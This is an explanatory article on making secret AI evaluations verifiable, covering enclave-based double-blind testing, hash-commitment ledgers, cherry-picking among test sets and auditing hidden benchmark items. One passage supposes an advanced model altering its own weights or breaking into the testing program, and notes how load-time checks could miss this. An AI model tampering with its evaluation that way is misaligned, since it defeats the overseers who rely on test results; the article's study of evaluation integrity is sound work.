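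The two "stop unless" lines matter because the attestation report covers only what the enclave has measured, so a program with the right hash can still process the wrong data. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports on enclaves that let WhatsApp users run AI on their private messages. Its advice to developers includes measuring critical data and never trusting data they haven't measured. In a dangerous-capability test, the critical data are the test items and the model weights.

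Whoever launches the enclave can also switch it off, so a developer that launches it could stop a run that seemed to be going badly and start again. The author can prevent this by requiring a reason before she uploads the items a second time, and by keeping a public count of the runs.

Transcripts can contain the test questions, so the program should send them only to the test author and give the developer just the score.

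Enclaves also protect data in medical AI testing. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports on a service that uses them to test a model on patient records without exposing the records or the model's code.

### The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its small private models, in an enclave. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the evaluators' questions. Trask and colleagues describe the method in their paper.

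Two evaluators ran separate tests. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, used questions from the reserve set of AILuminate, a benchmark made by the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

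The non-profit OpenMined provided PySyft, the software that coordinated the tests. The AILuminate test ran on a Google Cloud machine with one Nvidia H100 graphics processor and an Intel processor that encrypts its memory. Citing Nvidia, Trask and colleagues say this protection adds less than 5% computing overhead.

They set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The model's owner and the evaluator agree on a test and prepare their files.
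2. One of them launches the enclave and pays for it.
3. Each asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real files and code, with trade secrets blacked out.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the parties have agreed should receive it.

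Step 6 is difficult because blacked-out code could copy the questions and send them out of the enclave. To prevent this, PySyft provides a list of permitted operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that can't send anything over a network. A companion program checks that the blacked-out code uses only these operations, so the evaluator can approve code without reading all of it.

The tests ran successfully. An earlier trial in 2024, by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, had used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask and colleagues believe their trial is the first to protect one organisation's private model and another's private test at the same time. They found that time spent on legal agreements and code review had replaced computing cost as the main obstacle.

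The pilot did not publicly tie the run to a fixed test set, though. The paper, Google DeepMind's announcement and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* give no digest of either set of questions, no number of questions and no scores. The paper also gives no digest of the weights and describes no check of the questions against an earlier commitment.

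The paper calls the benchmark AILuminate AIRR 1.0 in one place and refers to the hazard definitions of AIRR 1.4 in another. A reader can't tell exactly which items and rules went into the test, a small question that a digest would have settled.

AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them themselves. This kept the answers away from Google, but the enclave's signed report doesn't cover the grading, so anyone who wants to check it needs the answers and the rubric.

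The secrecy also depends on several organisations:

- Google: an enclave is meant to protect its users from the owner of the machine. Here Google owned the machine and the model, and its services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in Google.
- The authors of the uninspected code: rewriting Gemini's software to use only permitted operations would have taken too much work, so some of it ran without inspection or a check against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
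- The builders of the operating system: Google publishes the expected hashes and the source code, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce it exactly.
- Intel and Nvidia: the lowest layers of the processor's software are secret, and a leak of the keys built into the chips would let someone forge a report.

Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to conspire to defeat an enclave. This is more reassuring when the cloud company has no stake in the test. An evaluator who worries mainly about Google could ask for the same procedure on another company's cloud, with an independent body verifying the report.

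They also speculate that enclaves could help in testing very advanced models. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its own weights or the testing program, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. But the measurements they describe happen as the software loads. They also warn that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the enclave had signed its report, and a model that broke into the testing program might do the same. Preventing such changes would take further checks during the run.

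Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics processor, but the biggest models need many machines, all of which would have to be in the protected environment. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step.

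## Opening commitments in public and accounting for the rest

Until somebody opens a commitment, its digest could belong to any file. In the example so far, the test author opens hers privately to one auditor. Two projects from 2026 promised to open theirs publicly, though neither involved a hazardous test set. Anthropic committed to reports of unrepaired software flaws, and eleven mathematicians committed to the answers to ten mathematics questions. Both kinds of secret can become safe to publish within months, but the answers to a dangerous-capability test may stay dangerous for decades.

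### Fifteen hashes of unrepaired flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in other people's software. Over 99% of these flaws were still unrepaired, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims difficult to verify, so they published hashes of documents about the flaws they mentioned.

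At the end of the post, Anthropic lists the SHA3-224 hashes of 15 documents, seven of them written reports and eight of them programs that demonstrate a flaw. The company promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 90 plus 45 days of reporting the flaw to the software's makers. Keeping the hash beside the link would be better, because a reader who never saved the hash would otherwise have nothing to compare the document with.

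Carlini and colleagues warn in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". None of the 15 hashes matches the SHA3-224 digest of an empty file, which begins 6b4e0342, so none of the files is empty. But a file containing one random sentence would also pass that test, so the warning is right in substance.

Outsiders cannot easily check the deadline, because it runs from the day Anthropic reports a flaw and the post gives no reporting dates. The two periods add up to 135 days, so a flaw reported on 7 April would have a deadline of 20 August. On 17 July, all 15 hashes were still in place without links. By then, a flaw reported on 1 March would have been three days overdue, one reported in April would have had weeks left, and one not yet reported would have had no deadline.

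The company's general policy makes the date even less certain. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), the software's maintainers normally get 90 days, and Anthropic normally publishes full technical details 45 days after a repair. Maintainers who are making progress can get 14 more days. If they release the repair on day 104, the usual 45-day wait puts publication on day 149, two weeks later than the April promise allows. Anthropic can also extend the wait when a repair is unusually hard to install, and it reserves the right to change deadlines in extenuating circumstances.

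These exceptions are reasonable because they protect the software's users, but they let an author miss a date without clearly breaking a promise. The April post would have been easier to check if it had given the reporting date for each hash and stated which rule applied when the two conflicted.

### The ledger

In May, Anthropic began publishing a much larger set of commitments in a public ledger. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Each entry is the SHA3-512 digest of a document about one finding. The April hashes were made with a different function, so a reader can't look them up in the ledger.

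The ledger reveals each finding in stages:

| Stage | What readers can see |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainers hear of the flaw | the hash and the commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends them a report | also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | also the finding's identifier, the software project and the type of flaw |

At the last stage, readers can normally download the committed document, compute its digest and compare it with the one in the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) gives the canonical encoding, which sorts the fields and leaves out spaces between them. The document includes a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and a digest of the program that demonstrates it. If Anthropic did not know something when it computed the hash, or chose not to commit to it, the field reads "null". A checker should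 look at which fields were null, because the hash doesn't commit Anthropic to anything it added later.

Each document records the severity rating that Claude had given the flaw when Anthropic computed the hash, so opening the document would expose any later attempt to lower that rating to match the maintainers'. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, the security company VulnCheck found that Claude had rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers had given only 51.3% those ratings.

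#### No random salt

Anthropic's published list of fields doesn't include a random salt. The closest thing to one is the finding's identifier, which ends in eight letters and digits. Even if Anthropic chooses them at random, there are at most 2.8 trillion combinations, and a machine that computes ten billion hashes a second could try them all in under five minutes.

The document's length keeps its contents hidden. A guesser would need to get every word and punctuation mark of the description and the reproduction steps right. This is a sound defence against guessing, but it does not stop someone from checking a stolen copy. A short answer key would lack this protection.

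#### How many entries Anthropic has opened

The dashboard lists public advisories, which are official notices about a flaw, for 98 different findings whose disclosure windows have closed, so at least 98 entries, or 1.3% of the ledger, have been opened. The dashboard gives no total of opened entries, and the true number may be higher because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without publishing an advisory.

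Many of the other entries are too recent to open, but the older ones are harder to account for. Anthropic (2026) had reported 1,596 findings by 22 May. By 2 November each of those reports was at least 164 days old, past the 135 days promised in April. Some turned out to be duplicates, and others may have had extensions. The dashboard doesn't show how many entries are overdue, so readers can't tell from its totals whether Anthropic is keeping to its schedule.

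Nearly three weeks after Anthropic launched its vulnerability disclosure ledger, Garrity examined it for VulnCheck in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. He counted 27 opened findings, ten sealed ones already past the 90-day mark, and 168 more that would reach it within 30 days. He also found that the policy's various periods and exceptions made the real deadline unclear. Anthropic has continued to open findings since then, but it is still unclear what counts as late.

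#### Commitment dates and withdrawn entries

In May, Anthropic wrote that its *Disclosure ledger* made it possible to prove a finding's commitment date without revealing the finding's contents. In an early version of the ledger, Anthropic promised to publish each hash as soon as an outside firm had validated the finding. By November, its description was more cautious, stating that "Date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash.

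An entry dated March could therefore contain a hash created in June. Outsiders can prove only that a hash existed by the time somebody independent saved or timestamped it. Anthropic makes timestamping fairly easy by publishing a checksum of the data behind each dated version of the dashboard, so one outside timestamp on the checksum would show that everything in that version existed by then.

The date matters because anyone can study a public repair and then write a report about the flaw it fixed. VulnCheck found 18 opened findings that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic may still have found those flaws first and been slow to report them. To show that it found them before the repair, Anthropic would need a hash that an outside party had dated before then, because its own record of the date isn't proof.

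Some entries are never opened. Anthropic marks a finding as withdrawn if it retracts the finding, learns that the problem was already known, or edits the details, which produces a new hash and a new entry. It marks a finding as a duplicate if the finding is the same as another of Anthropic's own. The hash and the date stay in the ledger either way. But if Anthropic withdraws an entry before opening it, readers never see the document or the reason, so they can't tell a corrected typo from an embarrassing mistake.

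Keeping these entries is still useful. In November, three of the dashboard's totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, were lower than in October. Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting many duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Because the hashes remain, readers can see which entries Anthropic has marked, even if they can't check every decision.

The ledger also lists only the flaws Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic counts 37,966 candidate flaws, about five times the ledger's 7,349 entries. This omission does little harm to the ledger's purpose, because one opened document is enough to show that Anthropic had that finding. The sealed entries neither weaken nor strengthen that evidence, and 7,349 hashes don't prove that there are 7,349 flaws.

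### Ten mathematics questions

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less and had never put the answers online. In the paper, dated 6 February, they said they had posted the answers in encrypted form and would release them on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the questions on an AI system, with full internet access.

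Like *Hashmarks*, the scheme makes the questions public and hides the answers, but it releases the whole answer key to everyone on one date. That date doesn't depend on anyone repairing anything, so readers can tell whether the release is late. Abouzaid and colleagues encrypted the answers instead of hashing them. Whether an encrypted file is binding depends on the encryption, as a later section explains.

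Opening the answers shows what the mathematicians believed the correct answers were and, if the encryption is binding, that they did not change them after seeing what the AI systems produced. Eight of the ten questions have yes-or-no answers, which a reader could compare with a system's answers in a minute. But a system that guessed at random would get four of the eight right on average, so the evidence of mathematical ability is in the proofs.

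The published answer can't settle whether a proof that uses a completely different method is correct. Abouzaid and colleagues set no formal grading scheme, and they point out that a question may have several valid proofs or counterexamples. A human expert has to read each attempt, and two experts could disagree about whether a gap in a proof is a small omission or a fatal error.

Several other disputes are possible even with the key in hand:

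- Human help: the mathematicians gave each system one attempt in their own tests, and expected that further conversation would improve the answers. They asked participants for complete transcripts, without which a reader can't tell how much of a proof came from the person.
- Timing: someone who publishes a proof on 14 February may have copied ideas from the key. An outside timestamp on the proof from before the release would rule this out.
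- Contamination: the mathematicians had tried questions on commercial AI systems before publishing them. They turned off data sharing, but knew that Google would still keep the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30.

The mathematicians also selected questions before publication, testing about 20 on AI systems over several weeks and publishing ten. Their criteria included a clear statement that fit on one page and no sign that they had missed an existing answer. They did not require the AI systems to fail, but they tested extra questions to find the limit of what the systems could solve. A commitment to all 20 before the tests would have let readers check which questions they left out.

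Abouzaid and colleagues avoided calling the ten questions a benchmark because there were too few of them and no grading rules. They planned a more formal second set a few months later, and were open to agreements to test AI models on it before making it public. The first questions were public while people tested the models, but the second set could stay secret until the models had answered. The mathematicians would then need a dated commitment to the questions as well as the answers. For later rounds, they planned to relax some limits on the questions, such as proof length.

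### Choosing which set to open

A test score is a rate, so interpreting the score on an opened set can require knowing about the sets that stay sealed. Suppose a developer writes its own tests and commits to 20 separate sets of 100 items each, all drawn at random from one large pool on which its model's true success rate is 50%. It gets an outside timestamp for every set, runs the model on all 20, and then opens only the set with the result it likes best.

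The standard deviation measures how far a score typically strays from the true rate by luck. For a success rate p and n independent items it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or five percentage points. The scores roughly follow a normal distribution, and the lowest of 20 draws from one is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean:

```
expected lowest  = 50 − 1.87 × 5 = 40.7%
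expected highest = 50 + 1.87 × 5 = 59.3%
```

An exact calculation also gives an expected lowest score of 40.7. Let X be the number of correct answers on one set. The probability that all 20 sets score at least s is P(X ≥ s)^20, and the expected lowest score is the sum of this probability over every s from 1 to 100.

The gap widens slowly as the number of sets grows:

| Sets of 100 items | Expected lowest score | Expected highest score |
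|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| 20 | 40.7% | 59.3% |
| 100 | 37.5% | 62.5% |

A developer who wants its model to look safe can open the set near 41%, and a campaigner who wants to raise an alarm can open the one near 59%. Neither has to break the hash function, forge a date or invent the model's answers. These figures assume that the sets differ only by chance, but an author who deliberately writes easy and hard sets can make the gap as wide as she likes.

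Choosing among test sets can easily move a score across a danger threshold. A model with a true success rate of 62%, tested on a random set of 200 items, scores below the 60% line from our example about 26% of the time. If the developer has five such sets to choose from, the chance that the model scores below the line on at least one is 1 − 0.74^5, or about 78%.

A reader who knows about all 20 sets can correct for the selection. If only one set existed and the true rate was 50%, a score of 41 or lower would occur 4.4% of the time. With 20 sets, the lowest score would be 41 or lower about 60% of the time. It would have to be 35 or lower for the result to be about as rare as 41 or lower on a single set. If the developer opens all 20 sets, the reader has 2,000 items instead of 100, and the margin of error shrinks from about ten percentage points to about two.

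### A complete numbered register

Readers can only make these corrections if they know how many sets there were. Authors can show this by numbering every commitment sequentially in a register, including those for practice sets, corrected versions and sets they later regret. The register should go in a witnessed public log, so that nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.

For our test author, the register might look like this:

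| No. | Committed in 2026 | Purpose | Open by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 February | practice on earlier models | 30 June | opened 12 June |
| 2 | 3 March | headline score for model M | 30 September | opened 21 September |
| 3 | 3 March | headline score for the next model | 31 March 2027 | sealed |
| 4 | 20 April | corrected key for no. 2, after the run | 30 September | opened 21 September |

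In this register, "open" means opening to the auditor, since the items are hazardous. Everyone can still see the numbers, purposes, dates and outcomes.

A single digest can cover many test sets, so counting the entries isn't enough. An author could put 20 sets in one Merkle tree, register the root as one entry and open only the most convenient branch. Each entry should state publicly how many sets and items it covers, and the author should have to open the whole manifest before any of the items. The auditor will then see if an entry that declared one set has a manifest listing 20.

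A register also needs a rule about what belongs in it, such as "every set that anyone runs on this model", so that a reader can recognise an omission. Garrity noticed that the ledger's first version omitted a flaw that Anthropic had already described publicly in April. The November list includes the flaw.

A developer can get round a register organised by author by using several identities. If it has 20 test sets, it can register one under its own name and the other 19 through contractors, subsidiaries or invented research groups. Each name then has a complete register with one entry. After the run, the developer publicises the register with the score it wants and abandons the rest. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Timestamp tokens don't expose it because they don't identify the committer.

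It would be better for an outside body, such as a government AI safety institute, to keep one register for each model under test. A score would count only if its test set was in that model's register before the run. Anyone who looks up the model would then see all 20 entries, whatever names are on them. The outside body would also have to screen new entries, since a rival could otherwise add hundreds of meaningless ones to make an honest score look cherry-picked.

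### A purpose for each entry

Test authors need practice items, spare items and corrected versions, so a reader shouldn't suspect selection just because the register has several entries. A stated purpose separates the set that will produce the headline score from the others, but it has to be specific enough to exclude them. "Headline score for model M, 200 items, one run on 10 March" is specific enough, while "safety evaluation" would fit any set in the register.

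The author also has to make each set's purpose public from the start. If she seals the purpose with the items, she could write "headline score" in all 20 manifests and open only one. If she adds the purpose after the run, she can label the sets with inconvenient results as practice.

Someone using several identities can defeat this rule too, because 20 research groups can each register a headline test of the same model. The model's register should allow only one headline entry for each kind of danger, and both the developer and the outside body should sign that entry before the run. Other groups may still publish their own scores, but none can later present its set as the agreed one. A developer that controls all the groups gains nothing from the extra sets, since it has already signed for one.

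### A deadline

Without a deadline, an author can keep an inconvenient set sealed forever while promising to open it soon. The register should give a calendar date for the opening from the start, such as 13 February for the mathematics answers. If the opening has to wait for an event, as with software repairs, the register should also give a latest date and record when the waiting period began.

All the sets for one model should have the same deadline, or at least deadlines before anyone makes an important decision based on the score. Otherwise the author could open the convenient set before the decision and the others after it. An extension should appear as a new line in the register, with the old date still visible.

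A deadline does little to deter someone who commits under the name of an invented research group, because nobody loses a reputation if the group misses it. The register could require each committer to be a legally registered organisation with a named person responsible for the opening, or to pay a deposit that it forfeits if it misses the date. With a deposit of $10,000 per entry, abandoning 19 sets would cost $190,000. This would deter a small research group, but a large AI company might consider it a cheap way to get a better score.

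### Reading a missed reveal

The register should also state in advance what readers will conclude if a commitment is never opened, and that conclusion must not leave the author better off for staying silent. A simple way to do this is to calculate the overall score twice, first counting every item in the missing sets as failed and then counting every one as solved.

Suppose the developer opens one of its 20 sets, with a score of 41 out of 100, and leaves 19 sealed. The model then has between 41 and 1,941 correct answers out of 2,000, or between 2% and 97%. That range is too wide for the opened set to be useful evidence of the overall rate. If the developer instead opens 19 sets averaging 50% and has accidentally lost the salt for the last one, the range is 47.5% to 52.5%. One honest accident adds only 5 percentage points of uncertainty, so the rule doesn't need many exceptions.

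If the single headline set is missing, there should be no score. A developer shouldn't be able to claim that its model stayed below the danger threshold if the set behind that claim never reached an auditor. If the author has a good reason for not opening the set to the agreed auditor, a second auditor could inspect the file and confirm both the digest and the reason. The entry should stay marked as missed, with the explanation beside it. Withdrawn entries need the same treatment, because otherwise an author could withdraw every set she doesn't want to open.

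A developer can get around this rule by registering test sets under several identities, if the reader doesn't know that the sets belong together. She sees one opened set from the developer and has no reason to include in her calculation 19 sealed sets that seem to come from strangers. If each model has its own register, all 20 sets appear in the same list, and she can include every set run on the model, whoever registered it.

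A register doesn't cover test sets that were never entered in it. Even without using several identities, a developer that writes the test items for its own model can try 20 sets privately, register only the one on which the model scored 41%, and run it again officially. The model will probably score about the same, and the register will show a single entry, opened on time. To prevent this, someone independent of the developer has to write the items, or the parties have to draw them at random from a committed pool, as in the previous section.

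## Checking the quality and relevance of hidden items

Suppose a test author fills in the answer key for 200 four-option questions at random. She commits to the file, gets an outside timestamp, runs the test in an enclave and opens everything on the agreed date. The digest matches, the timestamp is genuine and the enclave's report is valid, but any model, however dangerous, will score about 25%, far below the 60% threshold.

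Real test sets go wrong in less obvious ways. The answer key may be wrong, or an item may be ambiguous, too easy or too hard to tell models apart, or largely unrelated to the danger the test is meant to measure.

Wrong answer keys usually lower a score. If 20 of the 200 keys are wrong, a model that would get 65% on a correct key scores about 59.7%, with 58.5 points from items with correct keys and 1.2 from wrong answers that happen to match wrong keys. The lower score is unfair to the model on an ordinary benchmark, and on a dangerous-capability test it makes the model look safer than it is. A faulty grading program or rubric also lowers the score if it rejects right answers, but raises it if it accepts wrong ones.

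An ambiguous item has more than one defensible answer, but the key lists only one, so the score depends partly on guessing which answer the item's writer had in mind. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found items with duplicate options and items whose answer depends on an unstated convention. Such items can still be useful for training a model, because the errors average out over many examples, but they make poor test items because answers are scored as if the key were always correct.

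Very easy and very hard items add little information. Suppose every model solves 100 of the 200 items and no model solves 60 others. All scores then fall between 50% and 70%, and only the remaining 40 items separate the models. If every model solved 120 items, they would all reach the 60% threshold, making it useless.

Irrelevant items are harder to recognise because they contain no errors. A test of whether a model can help someone repair a bicycle might ask who invented the pneumatic tyre. The question is clear and the answer key is correct, but a good mechanic may not know the answer. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) calls this *construct misalignment* and also applies the term to items that mostly test whether a model can handle an odd format.

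### Errors in serious benchmarks

Carefully vetted items can contain errors too. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark whose problems are almost all secret. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* by Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review.

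On 12 June, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 out of the original 350. In the hardest tier, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of 50. Epoch owns the benchmark and reviewed all of it, so the 42% doesn't depend on a sample, although it may include errors too small to count as fatal.

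Publishing an item doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. An outside reader reported in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the first public sample problem was nonsense as stated, and that apparently nobody had told its author. The problem's author confirmed that it contained a nonsensical formula.

In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to repair real bugs in open-source software, and each repair is checked with a set of tests. In 2024, before anyone used the benchmark, software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of the 500. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any issue they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

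In 49 of these, the tests required details that the problem description didn't. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In 26 more, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. The remaining seven had other faults.

OpenAI picked the 138 problems because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so they aren't a random sample and the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the benchmark's rate would be 16.4%. It could be higher, because a review of problems that a model keeps failing will tend to miss tests that accept wrong answers.

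Some of the faulty problems also gave an early sign that GPT-5.2 had seen the answers in training, because it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. In the audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The other 445 tasks didn't get this closer review.

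*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outsider's audit of the whole set, reported that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, perhaps partly because OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass.

The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must have passed broken tasks making up at least 10% of the total, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory. A model can therefore score higher than the share of working tasks, and readers can't correct a score from the fault rate alone.

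These figures don't measure the fault rate of any dangerous-capability test. But a mathematician or programmer can usually tell whether an answer is right, while answers to questions about laboratory work are often harder to check. A hazardous test also has far fewer readers who might notice a mistake.

### Finding suspect items from the scores

An author can find some bad items by looking at which models solved which items, without rereading the whole set. If strong models fail an item that weak models solve, the item may be flawed.

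*BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, used a simple check after testing 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions. Its authors sent the 20 questions that the fewest models had solved, and 20 that every model had solved, back for expert review. They excluded 21 questions from the scores, two for removal and 19 for revision, and recalculated the results on the remaining 359 without rerunning any models.

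*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) searched for flawed items using a statistic that measures how closely success on one item correlates with success on the others. The researchers flagged the 50 most suspicious items in each of several benchmarks, and manual inspection confirmed serious flaws in up to 84% of them. Their expert also found 16 invalid questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, that an earlier revision had missed.

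The calculation needs only a table of right and wrong answers, so an auditor could do it for a secret test without seeing any questions. However, it needs results from many models, and each run outside an enclave exposes the items to another developer. The flagged items also can't be used to estimate the overall fault rate, because they are the ones most likely to be bad. Nor will the calculation reveal that every item in a test measures the same irrelevant skill, because the results on those items will still be consistent with one another.

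### Opening a random sample

An auditor can estimate the share of faulty items from a random sample. The author commits to the items in a Merkle tree, and a beacon value published later determines the sample. A beacon value can also determine which items from a larger pool go into the test. The author gives the experts the sampled items with their answer keys, rubrics and salts, and the experts check each one against the Merkle root before judging its quality.

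The author can't choose good items for the sample or repair a bad one after the beacon has picked it. Any selected item that she fails to open should count as faulty.

Let f be the share of faulty items in a large set. A randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − f, so n random items are all sound with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of drawing at least one faulty item is therefore:

```
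P(at least one faulty) = 1 − (1 − f)^n
```

If 10% of the items are faulty, an auditor who draws n items at random has at least a 95% chance of finding a faulty one when 0.9^n ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4, so the auditor needs 29 items, which give a 95.3% chance. At FrontierMath's original fault rate of 42%, six items would have been enough.

The same formula shows what a clean result means. Suppose the experts inspect 30 random items and find no fault. The 95% upper bound is the fault rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

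```
(1 − f)^30 = 0.05
f = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095
```

If more than about 9.5% of the items were faulty, fewer than one in twenty audits of 30 items would find no faults. After a clean audit, the auditor can therefore rule out fault rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could still be anywhere from zero to that limit.

The formula assumes a large set. In a small one, each sound item that the auditor opens leaves a higher share of faulty items among the rest, so she needs somewhat fewer:

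| Share of faulty items | Items to open, very large set | Items to open, set of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 13 |
| 10% | 29 | 27 |
| 5% | 59 | 51 |
| 1% | 299 | 155 |

Each row gives the number of items an auditor would have to open for a 95% chance of drawing at least one faulty item. A random audit is likely to expose a test with many faulty items but can easily miss a few. To catch a single wrong answer key in a set of 200 at that probability, the auditor would have to open 190 items.

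The drawback of an audit is that opening 30 of 200 items shows 15% of the test to people who didn't write it. If the auditor finds no faults in the sample and the author retires those 30 items, the auditor can still be 95% confident that no more than 17 of the remaining 170 are faulty. The number of items the auditor needs hardly depends on the size of the pool, so opening 30 items from the pool of 2,000 described earlier would expose only 1.5% of it. Because the commitment keeps the items unchanged, the audit can also wait until after the run, so that no auditor has to see the items before the model does.

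#### When reviewers miss faults

The arithmetic assumes that the experts recognise every fault they see. SWE-bench Verified suggests that they miss some, since three engineers had reviewed each problem before it entered the set. If reviewers notice only half of the faults, a true rate of 10% looks like 5%, and the auditor needs 59 items for the same assurance. Finding no faults in a sample of 30 then rules out only rates above about 19%.

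Experts will catch more wrong answer keys if they answer each item themselves before seeing the key. OpenAI took a similar precaution with SWE-bench Pro. Its engineers formed their own view of a task before reading the automated analysis, though they did see the reference solution.

If the experts do find faults, a sample of 30 gives only a rough estimate of the fault rate in the whole set. Three faulty items out of 30 is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval for the whole set runs from about 2% to 27%. The author can correct those three items in a new version, but any faults she hasn't found will remain. A second audit needs a new random sample, because the auditor would learn nothing about the other items by rechecking the repaired ones.

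#### Drawing more than once

An author could also make several commitments to the same items, wait for the beacon, and show the auditor only the commitment that gives the most favorable sample. New salts are enough to change the commitment, and the choice of sample usually depends on the commitment.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* calculates how much a test set's author would gain by choosing among several random draws. If 10 of 1,000 items are bad and 100 are opened, a single draw misses all the bad items 35% of the time. With five draws to choose from, the test set's author has an 88% chance of getting at least one sample with no bad items.

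The paper's protocol, NoCherry, requires the parties to agree in advance on a name for the audit and to register the commitment with several independent servers. An honest server accepts only one commitment under each name, and every required server must sign a receipt. A beacon value published a few seconds later determines the sample.

The author learns her sample as soon as the beacon value appears, so she might abandon a bad draw and falsely claim that a server failed to answer. To check, the auditor asks the servers directly which commitment they hold under that name. If the auditor finds one and the author can't produce all the receipts and openings for it, the audit fails. This rule is strict, because a real server failure also counts against the author.

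#### The audited set and the tested set

In the audit that *TRUCE* describes, the auditor picks the random positions herself. If she checks 100 random items and all are sound, she can conclude that at least 95% of the set is sound. If less than 95% were sound, all 100 items would pass at most about 0.6% of the time. Outsiders have to trust that she chose at random, which is a reason to prefer choosing the positions with a public randomness beacon.

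*TRUCE* warns that the owner could show auditors a good test set and then test the model with a poor one. Auditors can't detect this switch by sampling, however many items they check. Our author might write 200 careful items for the auditor but test the developer's model with the version whose answer key was chosen by rolling dice. The audit would correctly find no faults, and the model would still score about 25%.

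The auditor and the developer must therefore both receive the same C. *TRUCE* suggests using a zero-knowledge proof or, more simply, an enclave to show that the run uses the committed set. With the enclave program from the earlier section, the auditor only has to confirm that the signed result contains the same C she sampled from.

Sampling also can't show what the author left out, such as drafts she dropped after trying them on a model.

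### What software can prove without a reader

Some properties of a test set don't require anyone to read it. A program in an enclave can check a package that opens C and publish only whether it passed, or the author can give a zero-knowledge proof of the same result. For the set of 200 items, the program could establish that:

- the set contains 200 items and no exact duplicates
- every item has four options and exactly one keyed answer
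- each letter is correct about equally often, so a model can't do well by always answering B
- no item shares ten consecutive words with any question on a named public list
- a named older model scores between 30% and 80%

*TRUCE* notes that an audit can be any function of the model, the questions and the answers, which makes the last check possible. The check partly protects against a test that is much too easy or too hard. It would also catch the dice-rolled key, which passes the other four checks.

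A proof establishes only what the program tests, which is often less than the reader wants to know. The overlap check would miss a public question that had been reworded or translated. The check also covers only the list of public questions it used, so the result should include that list's digest. A program can confirm that every item has one keyed answer, but it can't confirm that the answer is right unless it can solve the item itself, which is possible for a sum but usually not for a question about a laboratory procedure.

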